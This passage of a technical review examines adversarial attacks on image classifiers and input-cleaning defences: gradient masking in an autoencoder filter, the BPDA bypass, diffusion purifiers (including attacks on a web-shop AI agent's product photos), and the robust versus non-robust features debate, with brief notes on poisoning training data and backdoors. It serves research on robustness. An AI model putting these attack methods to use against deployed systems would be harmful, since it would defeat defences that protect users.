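The smallest-change attack survives less well. Behind the filter, ResNet-50's accuracy was 53.83% at the attack's lowest setting and 8.50% at its highest. Folz and colleagues suspect that this attack fits too closely to peculiarities of the unfiltered classifier. A simpler explanation may be that its images end up only just across the decision boundary, because the attack searches for the smallest change that works and they ran it without a safety margin. A slight alteration by the filter could then push the images back. The repeated-step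 attack, by contrast, continues taking gradient steps after the label has changed. Perturbation size alone does not explain the difference, because when both perturbations had about 3% of the image's $L_2$ length, accuracy behind the filter was 12.76% for the smallest-change attack and 0.44% for the repeated-step attack.

Perturbations computed through the filter have little effect on the network without it. Repeated-step perturbations of this kind left the bare ResNet-50 with 72.31% accuracy, less than 4 points below its accuracy on clean images.

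### The plain autoencoder as a control

The perturbation passes through a filter tuned to keep the useful signal, but this is weak evidence that it belongs to that signal. It may survive only because the autoencoder reproduces its input faithfully, since even a perfect copy of an attacked image would fool the classifier. The repeated-step perturbation also passed through the plain autoencoder, which never received any information from a classifier, and left only 0.73% of images correctly labelled (last row of the table).

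If anything, tuning made the filter pass slightly less of the perturbation. After the single-step attack, accuracy was 73% of its clean value behind the tuned filter and 66% behind the plain autoencoder. Folz and colleagues did not test the plain autoencoder against the smallest-change attack, where the tuned filter removed much more of the damage, so we can't say whether tuning was responsible there or whether any slightly inexact copy of the image would have had the same effect.

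The experiment cannot settle the question, as the linear classifier described earlier shows. In Case A, the classifier responds to coordinates that are zero in all natural data. An autoencoder trained on such data has no examples of other values there, and may copy them if an attacker supplies them. Fine-tuning would not correct this, because it also uses only clean images, on which these coordinates do not affect the loss. In Case B, the attacked coordinates carry evidence of the class, so the perturbation would survive as well. A perturbation's survival therefore doesn't show whether it exploits useful patterns or directions of no use for classification.

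For the repeated-step attack on ResNet-50, the experiment does rule out a stronger version of "outside", in which the harmful part of the perturbation is in the detail that the tuned decoder discards.

### Is the protection gradient masking?

In the second row of the table, an attacker with full access to the filter still leaves 62.05% of images correctly labelled, while an attacker who ignores the filter and works on the bare classifier leaves only 2.65%. Both could change each pixel value by at most 5 levels, and the second attacker's perturbations were also shorter on average, at 1.7% of the image's length compared with 2.4%. Highly effective perturbations therefore exist within the limit, and the filter appears strong because the gradients computed through it fail to lead to them.

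This is a textbook sign of gradient masking, where a defence "does not have useful gradients" for constructing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several such signs. One is that attacks made without the defence's gradients beat attacks that use them. Another is that an attack allowed very large changes still fails on some images, since any classifier should fail when the changes are unlimited. Folz and colleagues present the fact that no attack entirely fooled their system as a strength. Even when pixel values could move by 80 levels, the repeated-step attack through the filter left 11.78% of images correctly labelled. That is weaker evidence of masking, because 80 levels is not an unlimited change and the attack took only ten steps. Some other signs are absent, since repeated steps did more damage than a single step and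 larger allowed changes did more than smaller ones.

In the conference version, Folz and colleagues consider the causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had identified, and argue that none explains the effect. The system is differentiable end to end, so its gradients always exist, and it contains no randomness. The additional layers make the gradients smaller, but the single-step and repeated-step attacks use only the gradient's sign, and the smallest-change attack rescales the gradient in a similar way.

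These points rule out only some causes of masking. Athalye and colleagues explicitly count defences as masking even when all their operations are differentiable, if following the gradient does not maximise the loss globally. One cause may be the pooling positions that SegNet's encoder passes to its decoder, because the gradient is computed as if they were fixed, although changing the image can shift them. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

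There is a standard attack for such cases. If a filter's output is close to its input, the attacker runs the image through the filter as usual but treats the filter as the identity function when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(A(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=A(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It replaces any part of a network that lacks a useful gradient with a differentiable approximation, but only when computing the gradient. They note that it can also help attack networks that are already differentiable.

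Folz and colleagues effectively ran this attack. They computed perturbations from the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction and tested them on the full system, which behaved much like an unprotected classifier. They correctly took this as confirmation that the filter protects by changing the gradients, and concluded that the new gradients are "useless for an adversarial attacker". But protecting a classifier this way is almost the definition of gradient masking. If the filter removed perturbations, it would also stop those computed without its gradients.

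An attacker needs only a copy of the bare classifier to compute its gradients and get around the filter, and Folz and colleagues were defending publicly available classifiers. The filtered ResNet-50 therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 2.65% at this budget, not 62.05%. The preprint treats this attack as a hypothetical worst case because Folz and colleagues assumed that getting around the filter would require a special transformation of the input.

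The formal definition of the defence has a related flaw. It requires that perturbations computed from gradients through the filter do not fool $f$ by itself. But the system in use applies the filter before $f$, so the relevant perturbations are those that fool the filter and $f$ together.

The plain autoencoder shows the same pattern, with 45.11% under the direct attack and 0.73% under the transferred one. Folz and colleagues were surprised that it resisted the direct attack, because Meng and Chen had reported that plain autoencoders fail against fully informed attackers on small images. They suggest that ImageNet photographs contain more structure irrelevant to the class, which would draw the gradient away from the object. The low figure under the transferred attack suggests that most of this resistance was masking too.

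### A proof that one set of perturbations contains the other

The preprint's appendix offers a formal proof about the two systems. Write $P_f$ for the perturbations that fool the bare classifier and $P_{f \circ A}$ for those that fool the filtered one. The claim is

$$P_f \subseteq P_{f \circ A}$$

The proof starts from these premises:

- Every perturbation comes either from gradients of the bare classifier or from gradients of the filtered one.
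- Perturbations from the bare classifier's gradients fool the bare classifier.
- Perturbations from the bare classifier's gradients also fool the filtered classifier.
- Perturbations from the filtered classifier's gradients do not fool the bare classifier.

No perturbation fools the bare classifier but not the filtered one, because a perturbation computed from the bare classifier's gradients must also fool the filtered classifier, and one computed from the filtered classifier's gradients cannot fool the bare classifier.

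The proof is valid, but its premises already contain nearly everything it is meant to establish. One premise assumes the cross-test result, that any perturbation that fools the classifier alone also fools it when the image is filtered first. The evidence for this premise comes from one network (ResNet-50) and one attack (the repeated-step method) at one perturbation size. Folz and colleagues also round each average accuracy to "fools" or "does not fool" and then treat the result as true of every perturbation.

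Other results in the same preprint contradict the premises. At its lowest setting, the smallest-change attack fools the bare ResNet-50 on nearly every image, but with the filter in place the network labels 53.83% of images correctly. Most of these perturbations therefore belong to $P_f$ but not to $P_{f \circ A}$. Folz and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks and perturbation sizes would give different values, and they call the relation approximate. The conference version omits the proof and relies only on the cross-tests.

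Even if the containment held exactly, it would count against the defence, because the filtered classifier would be vulnerable to every perturbation that fools the unfiltered one, and possibly to more.

### Input-cleaning defences since 2018

Other defences from the same period did no better. Athalye and colleagues examined nine accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The attacks reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% for the image transformations by Guo and colleagues, whose test conditions the DFKI group had closely followed. A method that used a generative model to move CIFAR-10 images back towards natural ones kept 9% accuracy.

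Learned image compressors are the modern methods most similar to the DFKI filter, since many of them are deterministic autoencoders. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed several in front of a ResNet-50 and tried different attacks on each, including attacks that used gradients through the compressor, the identity approximation, or a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. They distinguish distortion, the difference between a reconstruction and its original, from realism, how closely reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. A realistic compressor may replace the lost texture of a tree's leaves with invented but plausible leaves.

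With perturbations of up to 4/255, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.98% after a compressor trained only for low distortion and 11.83% after its realistic counterpart. With the best realistic compressor, accuracy was 39.00% at 4/255, 21.10% at 8/255 and 6.40% at 16/255. Räber and colleagues explain that a compressor that distorts the image too little preserves the perturbation, while one that distorts it too much destroys the content. The plain-autoencoder control fits this explanation, since its accurate copy preserved the attack. Räber and colleagues also argue that gradient masking does not explain the benefit of realism. But their attacks normally took only ten steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

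Many newer defences add randomness. Folz and colleagues had already found that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels to attacked images before filtering them raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.65% to 50.48%. But the attack did not account for the noise. An attacker who expects noise can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

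Diffusion purifiers use this effect as a defence. They add noise to the input and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural images step by step. The first evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this type, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two later studies with better attacks found about 46%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random draws as well, and concluded that such purifiers evade attacks through randomness and "lack the ability to purify adversarial perturbations".

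Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separated the effect of removing perturbations from the effect of randomness. Under an attack of repeated gradient steps, a CIFAR-10 classifier with purified inputs kept 71.9% accuracy when the random draws changed at every run, but 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same draws. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 63.7% and 29.5%. Researchers disagree about whether reusing the draws is a fair test of security, since a real attacker would not normally know them. But it is the right test of whether the purifier removes perturbations, because it takes away the protection that unpredictable draws provide.

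Purification does not restore the original image either. Liu and Wei found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were an average $L_2$ distance of 1.08 from the clean originals, while purified ones were 3.64 away. The protection comes from contraction. For fixed random draws, the purifier maps nearby images to outputs that are much closer together, and it shrank a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 to 0.24. Stronger contraction was associated with higher robust accuracy. According to their analysis, contraction mainly shrinks off-manifold changes and largely preserves differences along the manifold of natural images. This is closer to the original idea of a filter that keeps natural variation and removes the perturbation, but an attack through the purifier still succeeds on most images.

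Diffusion purifiers also differ from the DFKI filter in that they block most perturbations computed for the bare classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. These ordinary perturbations succeeded against DiffPure and three other diffusion purifiers on only 5% to 6% of images, whereas nearly all passed through the DFKI filter at a similar budget. Diffusion purifiers visibly alter even clean images, while blurring and compression leave an image almost unchanged. Whether an ordinary perturbation survives thus seems to depend heavily on how closely the filter copies its input.

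This protection largely disappears when the attacker computes the perturbation through a diffusion purifier, even one that differs from the target's. Wang and colleagues used a small purifier with only three denoising steps, and their perturbations fooled the eight target systems on 58.0% to 96.2% of images, depending on the system. The average success rate, which also counts attacks on the classifier without a purifier, was 80.4%. The attacker needed access to the classifier, which was the same in every system.

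Attacks that limit how visible the change is, rather than the largest change to any pixel, can be even more damaging. *TARO* (2026) reports that one such attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers, though the paper's new purifier retained higher accuracy.

Purifiers remain useful against attackers who do not know about them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested them on an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and chooses a product. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, and could change one product photo by up to 64 levels per pixel value. A diffusion purifier kept accuracy at 85.0% under attack and lowered it by 3 points on clean pages. Compression, coarser colours and added noise kept at most 40.0% under attack when they lowered clean accuracy by no more than 3 points. These simple methods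 are much less effective when the attacker knows about them. In an earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but attackers who optimised through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

Cleaning can also remove information that the network needs. The same purifier normally shrinks its input to 256 by 256 pixels. When the agent answered questions about text in photographs, this version lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points for a version that worked at full resolution. The shrinking had made small lettering unreadable.

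## Do the directions that fool a network also help it classify?

A filter that copies its input faithfully passes on a perturbation whether or not it changes anything useful for classification. Researchers have tested usefulness more directly by removing directions from images to see whether accuracy and vulnerability fell together, and by training new networks on perturbed images to see whether those networks could recognise ordinary ones.

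### Accuracy and attacks in the same few directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks are most vulnerable along the directions that give them their accuracy. A direction here is a fixed pattern of pixel changes that one can add to any image in any amount.

To find directions tied to a class, such as "frog", they took the images that a network assigned to other classes and moved each one to the boundary with "frog". They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear to find the smallest change that alters the label. To measure how the boundary bends at each of these points, they computed the second derivatives of the difference between the two class scores. They then averaged these derivatives across the points, and the eigenvectors of the average gave a list of directions ordered by curvature. The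 average is informative only if the boundary bends along similar directions around different images, which it largely does.

Jetley and colleagues found that moving images along the most positively curved directions pushed them into a class, and moving them along the most negatively curved ones pushed them out. Flat directions had almost no effect on the scores. For one CIFAR-10 network, either adding or subtracting a pattern resembling stray gashes turned a bird into a frog. The effect of each pattern on a class score also varied little from image to image. This explains why a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, can fool a network on a large share of images.

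Jetley and colleagues then tested whether networks use these directions on ordinary images. They kept only the part of each image that lies in a chosen set of directions:

$$x_d = Q_d Q_d^{\top} x$$

The columns of $Q_d$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions, with $d$ directions per class. A fairly small number of the most curved directions often determined the network's decision, while the flattest contributed very little. The more a set of directions helped classification, the larger the share of a typical adversarial perturbation's length that lay within it. When Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to less useful directions, it needed larger perturbations to fool the network.

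Jetley and colleagues also tested a defence that discards some directions. They shrank each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, enlarged it again to 227 by 227 pixels and passed it to AlexNet. They computed DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet without this resizing, then multiplied them by up to ten. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the share of attacked images whose label differed from AlexNet's original prediction.

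| Reduced width in pixels | Clean accuracy | Fooled, original perturbation | Fooled, 5 times larger | Fooled, 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.75% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

AlexNet lost less than 10 points of accuracy on images shrunk to 100 pixels wide, which have less than a fifth as many values as the originals. The unscaled perturbations fooled it much less often, but most of this protection disappeared when the perturbations were scaled up. Even at ten times its original size, a perturbation has only about 2.4% of the norm of an average image. The fooling rate also counts labels that changed because of the shrinking itself, which probably explains why the unscaled rate rises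 as images get smaller. An attack designed for the shrunken images was as effective as the original attack was on full-sized ones.

The link between accuracy and vulnerability is partly a matter of algebra, however. For the linear classifier described earlier, with score $s(x) = w \cdot x$, DeepFool always moves an image along $w$. Keeping only the part of the image along $w$ leaves its score unchanged:

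$$w \cdot \frac{w w^{\top} x}{\|w\|^2} = w \cdot x$$

Accuracy therefore stays the same both in Case A, where the attacked coordinates are zero in every natural image, and in Case B, where they help classification. Jetley and colleagues show that accuracy and vulnerability both depend on the few directions to which a network responds, but they don't show whether all of those directions carry information about the class.

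### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made a stronger claim, that perturbations can work by changing patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho > 0$ if it correlates with the label:

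$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful for some $\gamma > 0$ if it still does so after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Nothing in ordinary training favors robust features, because any useful feature lowers the loss.

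Case B contains both robust and non-robust features. Multiplying any further coordinate by 100 gives a feature that equals $y$ on every image. With a budget of 0.02 per coordinate, this feature's worst-case value is $1 - 2 = -1$, so it is non-robust. The coordinate $x_0$ has a worst-case value of 0.98, so it is robust.

The definition also admits features it was probably not meant to cover. In Case A, no further coordinate counts as a feature, because none varies. But the whole score $s(x)$ counts as useful and non-robust, because it equals $y$ on every image and changes sign under attack. Its weakness comes entirely from uninformative coordinates. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed combinations of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition vacuous, since every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart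 that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow such combinations, and rely on their experiments to exclude them.

### Training on robust features alone

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and treated the values just before its class scores, written $g(x)$, as the features it uses. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted it by gradient descent until its features nearly matched:

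$$\min_{x_r} \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2$$

Ilyas and colleagues gave the new image $x_r$ the label of $x$. Features that the robust network ignores should come from the unrelated starting image, so they should not help predict this label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset in the same way, using a normally trained ResNet-50 instead of the robust network. They then trained new networks on each dataset without attacks and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

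| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Normal, dataset from robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Normal, dataset from standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The same training procedure produced a fairly robust network or an entirely vulnerable one, depending on the data. This is good evidence that vulnerability does not come from the training procedure alone. But the new dataset gave much less robustness than adversarial training, especially at the larger budget.

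*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and found a robust accuracy of 18.93% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85%. Robust accuracy was 12.37% under an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, which allows perturbations with an $L_2$ length of up to 0.87. The paper concludes that the dataset gives a false sense of robustness. Its results seem to support a milder conclusion, that the effect is repeatable but weakens as the budget grows. The effect also depends on data augmentation. Without random flips and crops during training, robust accuracy at the $L_2$ budget fell from 19.49% to 8.24%.

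### Learning from wrong labels

The better-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues uses perturbations as training data. They chose a target class for every training image, perturbed the image until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it with that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had an $L_2$ length of at most 0.5. To a person, the resulting dataset would look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

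The target class was random in one version and the class after the image's true class in the other. In the second version, every dog was therefore labeled "frog". Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images and labels, then tested them on unmodified images with correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal.

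| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more surprising, because a network that learned only from the visible dogs would label real dogs as frogs and score close to 0%. The new network labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, so it must have learned something about real frogs from the perturbations on pictures of dogs.

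The two linear cases show why this would fail if perturbations carried no class information. In Case A, the attacker shifts the further coordinates of a class-one image by $-0.01$ and relabels it "class two". The new training set then pairs "class two" with $x_0 = +1$ and further coordinates of $-0.01$, and "class one" with the opposite signs. On ordinary images the further coordinates are zero, so the new classifier can use only $x_0$, and it gets every image wrong because it has learned to match each value of $x_0$ with the wrong class.

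In Case B, the attacker shifts the further coordinates by $-0.02$, from 0.01 to $-0.01$, their value in real class-two images. Suppose the new classifier learns a weight of $-1$ for $x_0$ and 0.02 for each further coordinate. It fits its odd training labels and also correctly gives an ordinary class-one image a score of $-1 + 2 = 1$. The classifier can therefore succeed on ordinary images only if the attack moved something that differs between the real classes.

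A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the next-class dataset with perturbations from the standard network, a network trained on it gave 43.7% of ordinary images their true label and 16.2% the shifted label. When they used an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave only 5.8% the true label and 65.5% the shifted one, because it had learned from the visible content.

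Nakkiran points out that an attacker can use the same effect to make a network learn the wrong classes, by imperceptibly perturbing every training image towards another class while leaving the labels correct. By the figures above, the network would give shifted labels to about 43.7% of ordinary images.

### Leaked features and copied networks

These results prompted a series of comments in the journal *Distill*. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features could leak into the random-label dataset. An image's visible content doesn't predict its label in that dataset, so even a slight push along a robust feature creates a correlation that a new network can learn. Goh trained a linear model on only ten features, all taken from a robust linear classifier. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images when trained on the random-label dataset, but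 only 6.81% when trained with next-class labels, which is worse than guessing.

Some of the 63.3% in the table may thus come from robust features, and a more powerful model might find more of them. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that it had designed the next-class version partly to rule out this explanation, since the robust features there point to the original class and the perturbation is too small to reverse them.

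*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another test, a network trained on pictures of clothing, with labels from a digit classifier, recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits. Wallace concludes that wrong labels from a trained network contain information about that network, so the new network partly copies it.

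Engstrom and colleagues agree that copying takes place, but argue that the new network copies useful features. For example, an early network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on that label can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is correct for many frog pictures. This reply seems sound for the next-class dataset. Wallace's unperturbed images can resemble the class they are wrongly labeled as, but in the next-class dataset a fixed rule sets each label from the image's original class, so only the perturbation can link a picture of a dog to real frogs.

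### Perturbations that fool a network but teach nothing about the target class

Even if a perturbation contains class information, something else in it may be what fools the network. Nakkiran tested this by building perturbations that fool one network $f$ but not ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same data from different random starts. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x, y_t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

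where $y$ is the true class and $y_t$ the target. The loss falls when $f$ moves towards the wrong class while the other networks stay with the right one. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran measured how often the perturbations produced the target label in $f$ and in a newly trained network, then repeated the experiment with next-class labels.

| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on it, true labels | Same, shifted labels |
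|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, $L_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the network they were made for about as reliably as ordinary ones, but they rarely transfer, and a new network trained on them does not learn to recognise the target class. They may still contain class information by strengthening features of the true class, because the second part of the loss favours changes that make the other networks more confident in that class. Either way, an attack can succeed without the target-class patterns that other networks recognise.

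Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing flaws in networks would not remove all of it. They also see Nakkiran's results as support for their view that a perturbation transfers when two networks rely on similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on the next-class dataset, and those that learned more from it were also fooled more often by perturbations made for the original ResNet-50. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they do not transfer and training on them does not help a network classify unperturbed images.

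Nakkiran suspects that standard attacks mix a useful component with a random one, and that the useful part gets in because the gradient contains both. Engstrom and colleagues also reply, less convincingly, that a small useful part would leave a new network relying mainly on visible content, whereas theirs relied more on the perturbations (43.7% against 16.2%). But in Nakkiran's replication with the standard $L_\infty$ attack, the network relied more on visible content (40.4% against 23.7%). The amount of useful signal in a perturbation therefore seems to vary with the attack and its settings, and the 2019 experiments do not show how much of the fooling that signal causes.

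Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no vulnerable direction. The images are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images was also robust after one epoch. But once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. Overfitting to wrong labels can thus create vulnerability on its own. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another source, the way networks store many features in few dimensions.

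### When learning from perturbations works

A linear classifier shows how information gets from one network to another through perturbations. Suppose its weight vector is $w$, and an attacker moves each of $N$ training images $x_i$ a distance $\epsilon$ towards a random label $t_i = \pm 1$. Each perturbation is then $\epsilon\, t_i\, w / \|w\|$. A new linear classifier that starts from zero has, after one gradient step, weights proportional to

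$$\sum_i t_i x_i + N \epsilon \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The sum on the left has random signs, so it grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, while the other term grows as $N$. With enough images, the new classifier therefore points in nearly the same direction as the old one, and works on ordinary images if the old one did.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved similar results for networks with one hidden layer and training images all perpendicular to one another. They showed that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for a new network trained on them to generalise. Under mild conditions, the new network's decision boundary matches that of a normally trained network except in certain regions.

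*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the earlier assumption that images are perpendicular to each other, which is far from true of natural images. For any data distribution, if the networks are wide enough, those trained on the mislabelled perturbed images make the same predictions as those trained on clean images with correct labels. The setup has two classes, random target labels and a fixed last layer.

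These proofs explain why learning from perturbations can work, but using random labels does not rule out Goh's loophole. In Case A, an attacker who may move all coordinates would also push $x_0$ slightly towards the target label, and with enough images a new classifier could learn the right sign of $x_0$ from that push alone. The proofs therefore support the claim that perturbations contain class information more strongly than they support the claim that this information is non-robust.

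### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. They tested three methods:

- **Contrastive learning**, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture.
- **Masked image modelling**, in which it predicts hidden parts of a picture.
- **Diffusion**, in which it learns to remove noise.

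After this training they fitted a linear classifier to the network's outputs. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary images, so a ratio of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the dataset of non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 with supervised training, 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. The robust dataset gave 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 for the same three methods. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning gave 0.433 there for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones, and the lowest non-robust ratio for any method was 0.307. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network were similarly specialised, giving 60.02% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.71% under supervised training.

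Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare them to backdoors, meaningless patterns that someone plants in training data to trigger a chosen label. The comparison seems too strong, because networks trained on non-robust features classify ordinary test images well. A planted pattern cannot help classify those images, since it does not appear in them.

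The construction of the dataset may explain much of the drop. Each picture visibly shows one thing, but its label corresponds to a faint pattern. Training without labels does little to preserve that pattern. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore many small alterations, and faint patterns contribute little to the errors that the other two methods minimise. The classifiers that Palacio and colleagues tested likewise lost accuracy when an autoencoder removed detail that hardly affected its squared error. These methods can therefore discard a pattern that predicts the class very well. Li and colleagues show that a network's use of non-robust features depends on its training objective.

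Li and colleagues' transfer tests fit this conclusion. Perturbations transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. However, when they simplified the contrastive attack so that it only pushed the network's output away from its original value, accuracy fell to 33.20%, so the separation between training methods is only partial.

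### What people can recognise in a perturbation

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, and a perturbation computed from a single network usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that the noise obscures recognisable content. They attacked each image with 270 ImageNet networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the image per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. Averaging should mostly cancel out anything peculiar to one network and leave what the networks have in common.

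The averaged perturbations showed recognisable objects. Menn and colleagues inverted them, rescaled them for display and asked twelve people to match each one to one of 20 classes. On average, participants chose the correct class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which had not contributed to the averages, identified up to 56% of them, but only about 5% of perturbations from a single network.

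People recognised the object already in the photograph. These attacks aimed only to remove the correct label, and the perturbations resembled a faint negative of the object, an effect Menn and colleagues call masking. Attacks towards a chosen class can also add features of that class, but these features differ between networks, so they are harder to see in an average. The study is therefore better evidence that attacks weaken useful signal than that they insert signal from another class. There is some separate evidence that people can anticipate the label a network will give. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were well above chance.

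The averaged perturbations also fooled networks that were not used to make them. Menn and colleagues changed every pixel by 0.02, up or down, to make the attacks equally large. Four test networks labelled 81.8% of the clean images correctly on average, and random changes of this size did not affect their accuracy. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 lowered average accuracy to 63.3%, even though that ResNet-50 was one of the four test networks. The averaged perturbations lowered it to 13.2%.

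Menn and colleagues think networks fail mainly because of the recognisable content in perturbations. That fits attacks that transfer between networks, but it cannot be true of every attack, because Nakkiran suppressed the effect on other networks and still fooled the target 98.6% of the time. Averaging over many networks isolates the part of a perturbation that they share, while Nakkiran's method isolates a part that works on only one network, and either part is enough to fool a network.

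## Can a network respond to directions that carry no class information and ignore ones that do?

In Case A, a classifier can respond strongly to the idle coordinates even though they carry no information about the class. Whether real networks do this depends on how training sets the weights along such directions. A network can also ignore directions that do carry class information, because once it can tell the classes apart, it gains little from using further evidence.

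### A boundary that runs close to the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, doubted that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. A perturbation can change more pixels in a larger image, but the score it has to overcome is normally larger too. To test this, they trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an $L_2$ change of 4.6 at 28 by 28 pixels and 31 at 200 by 200, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. This argument doesn't apply to Case A, because its additional coordinates add nothing to the score of a natural image.

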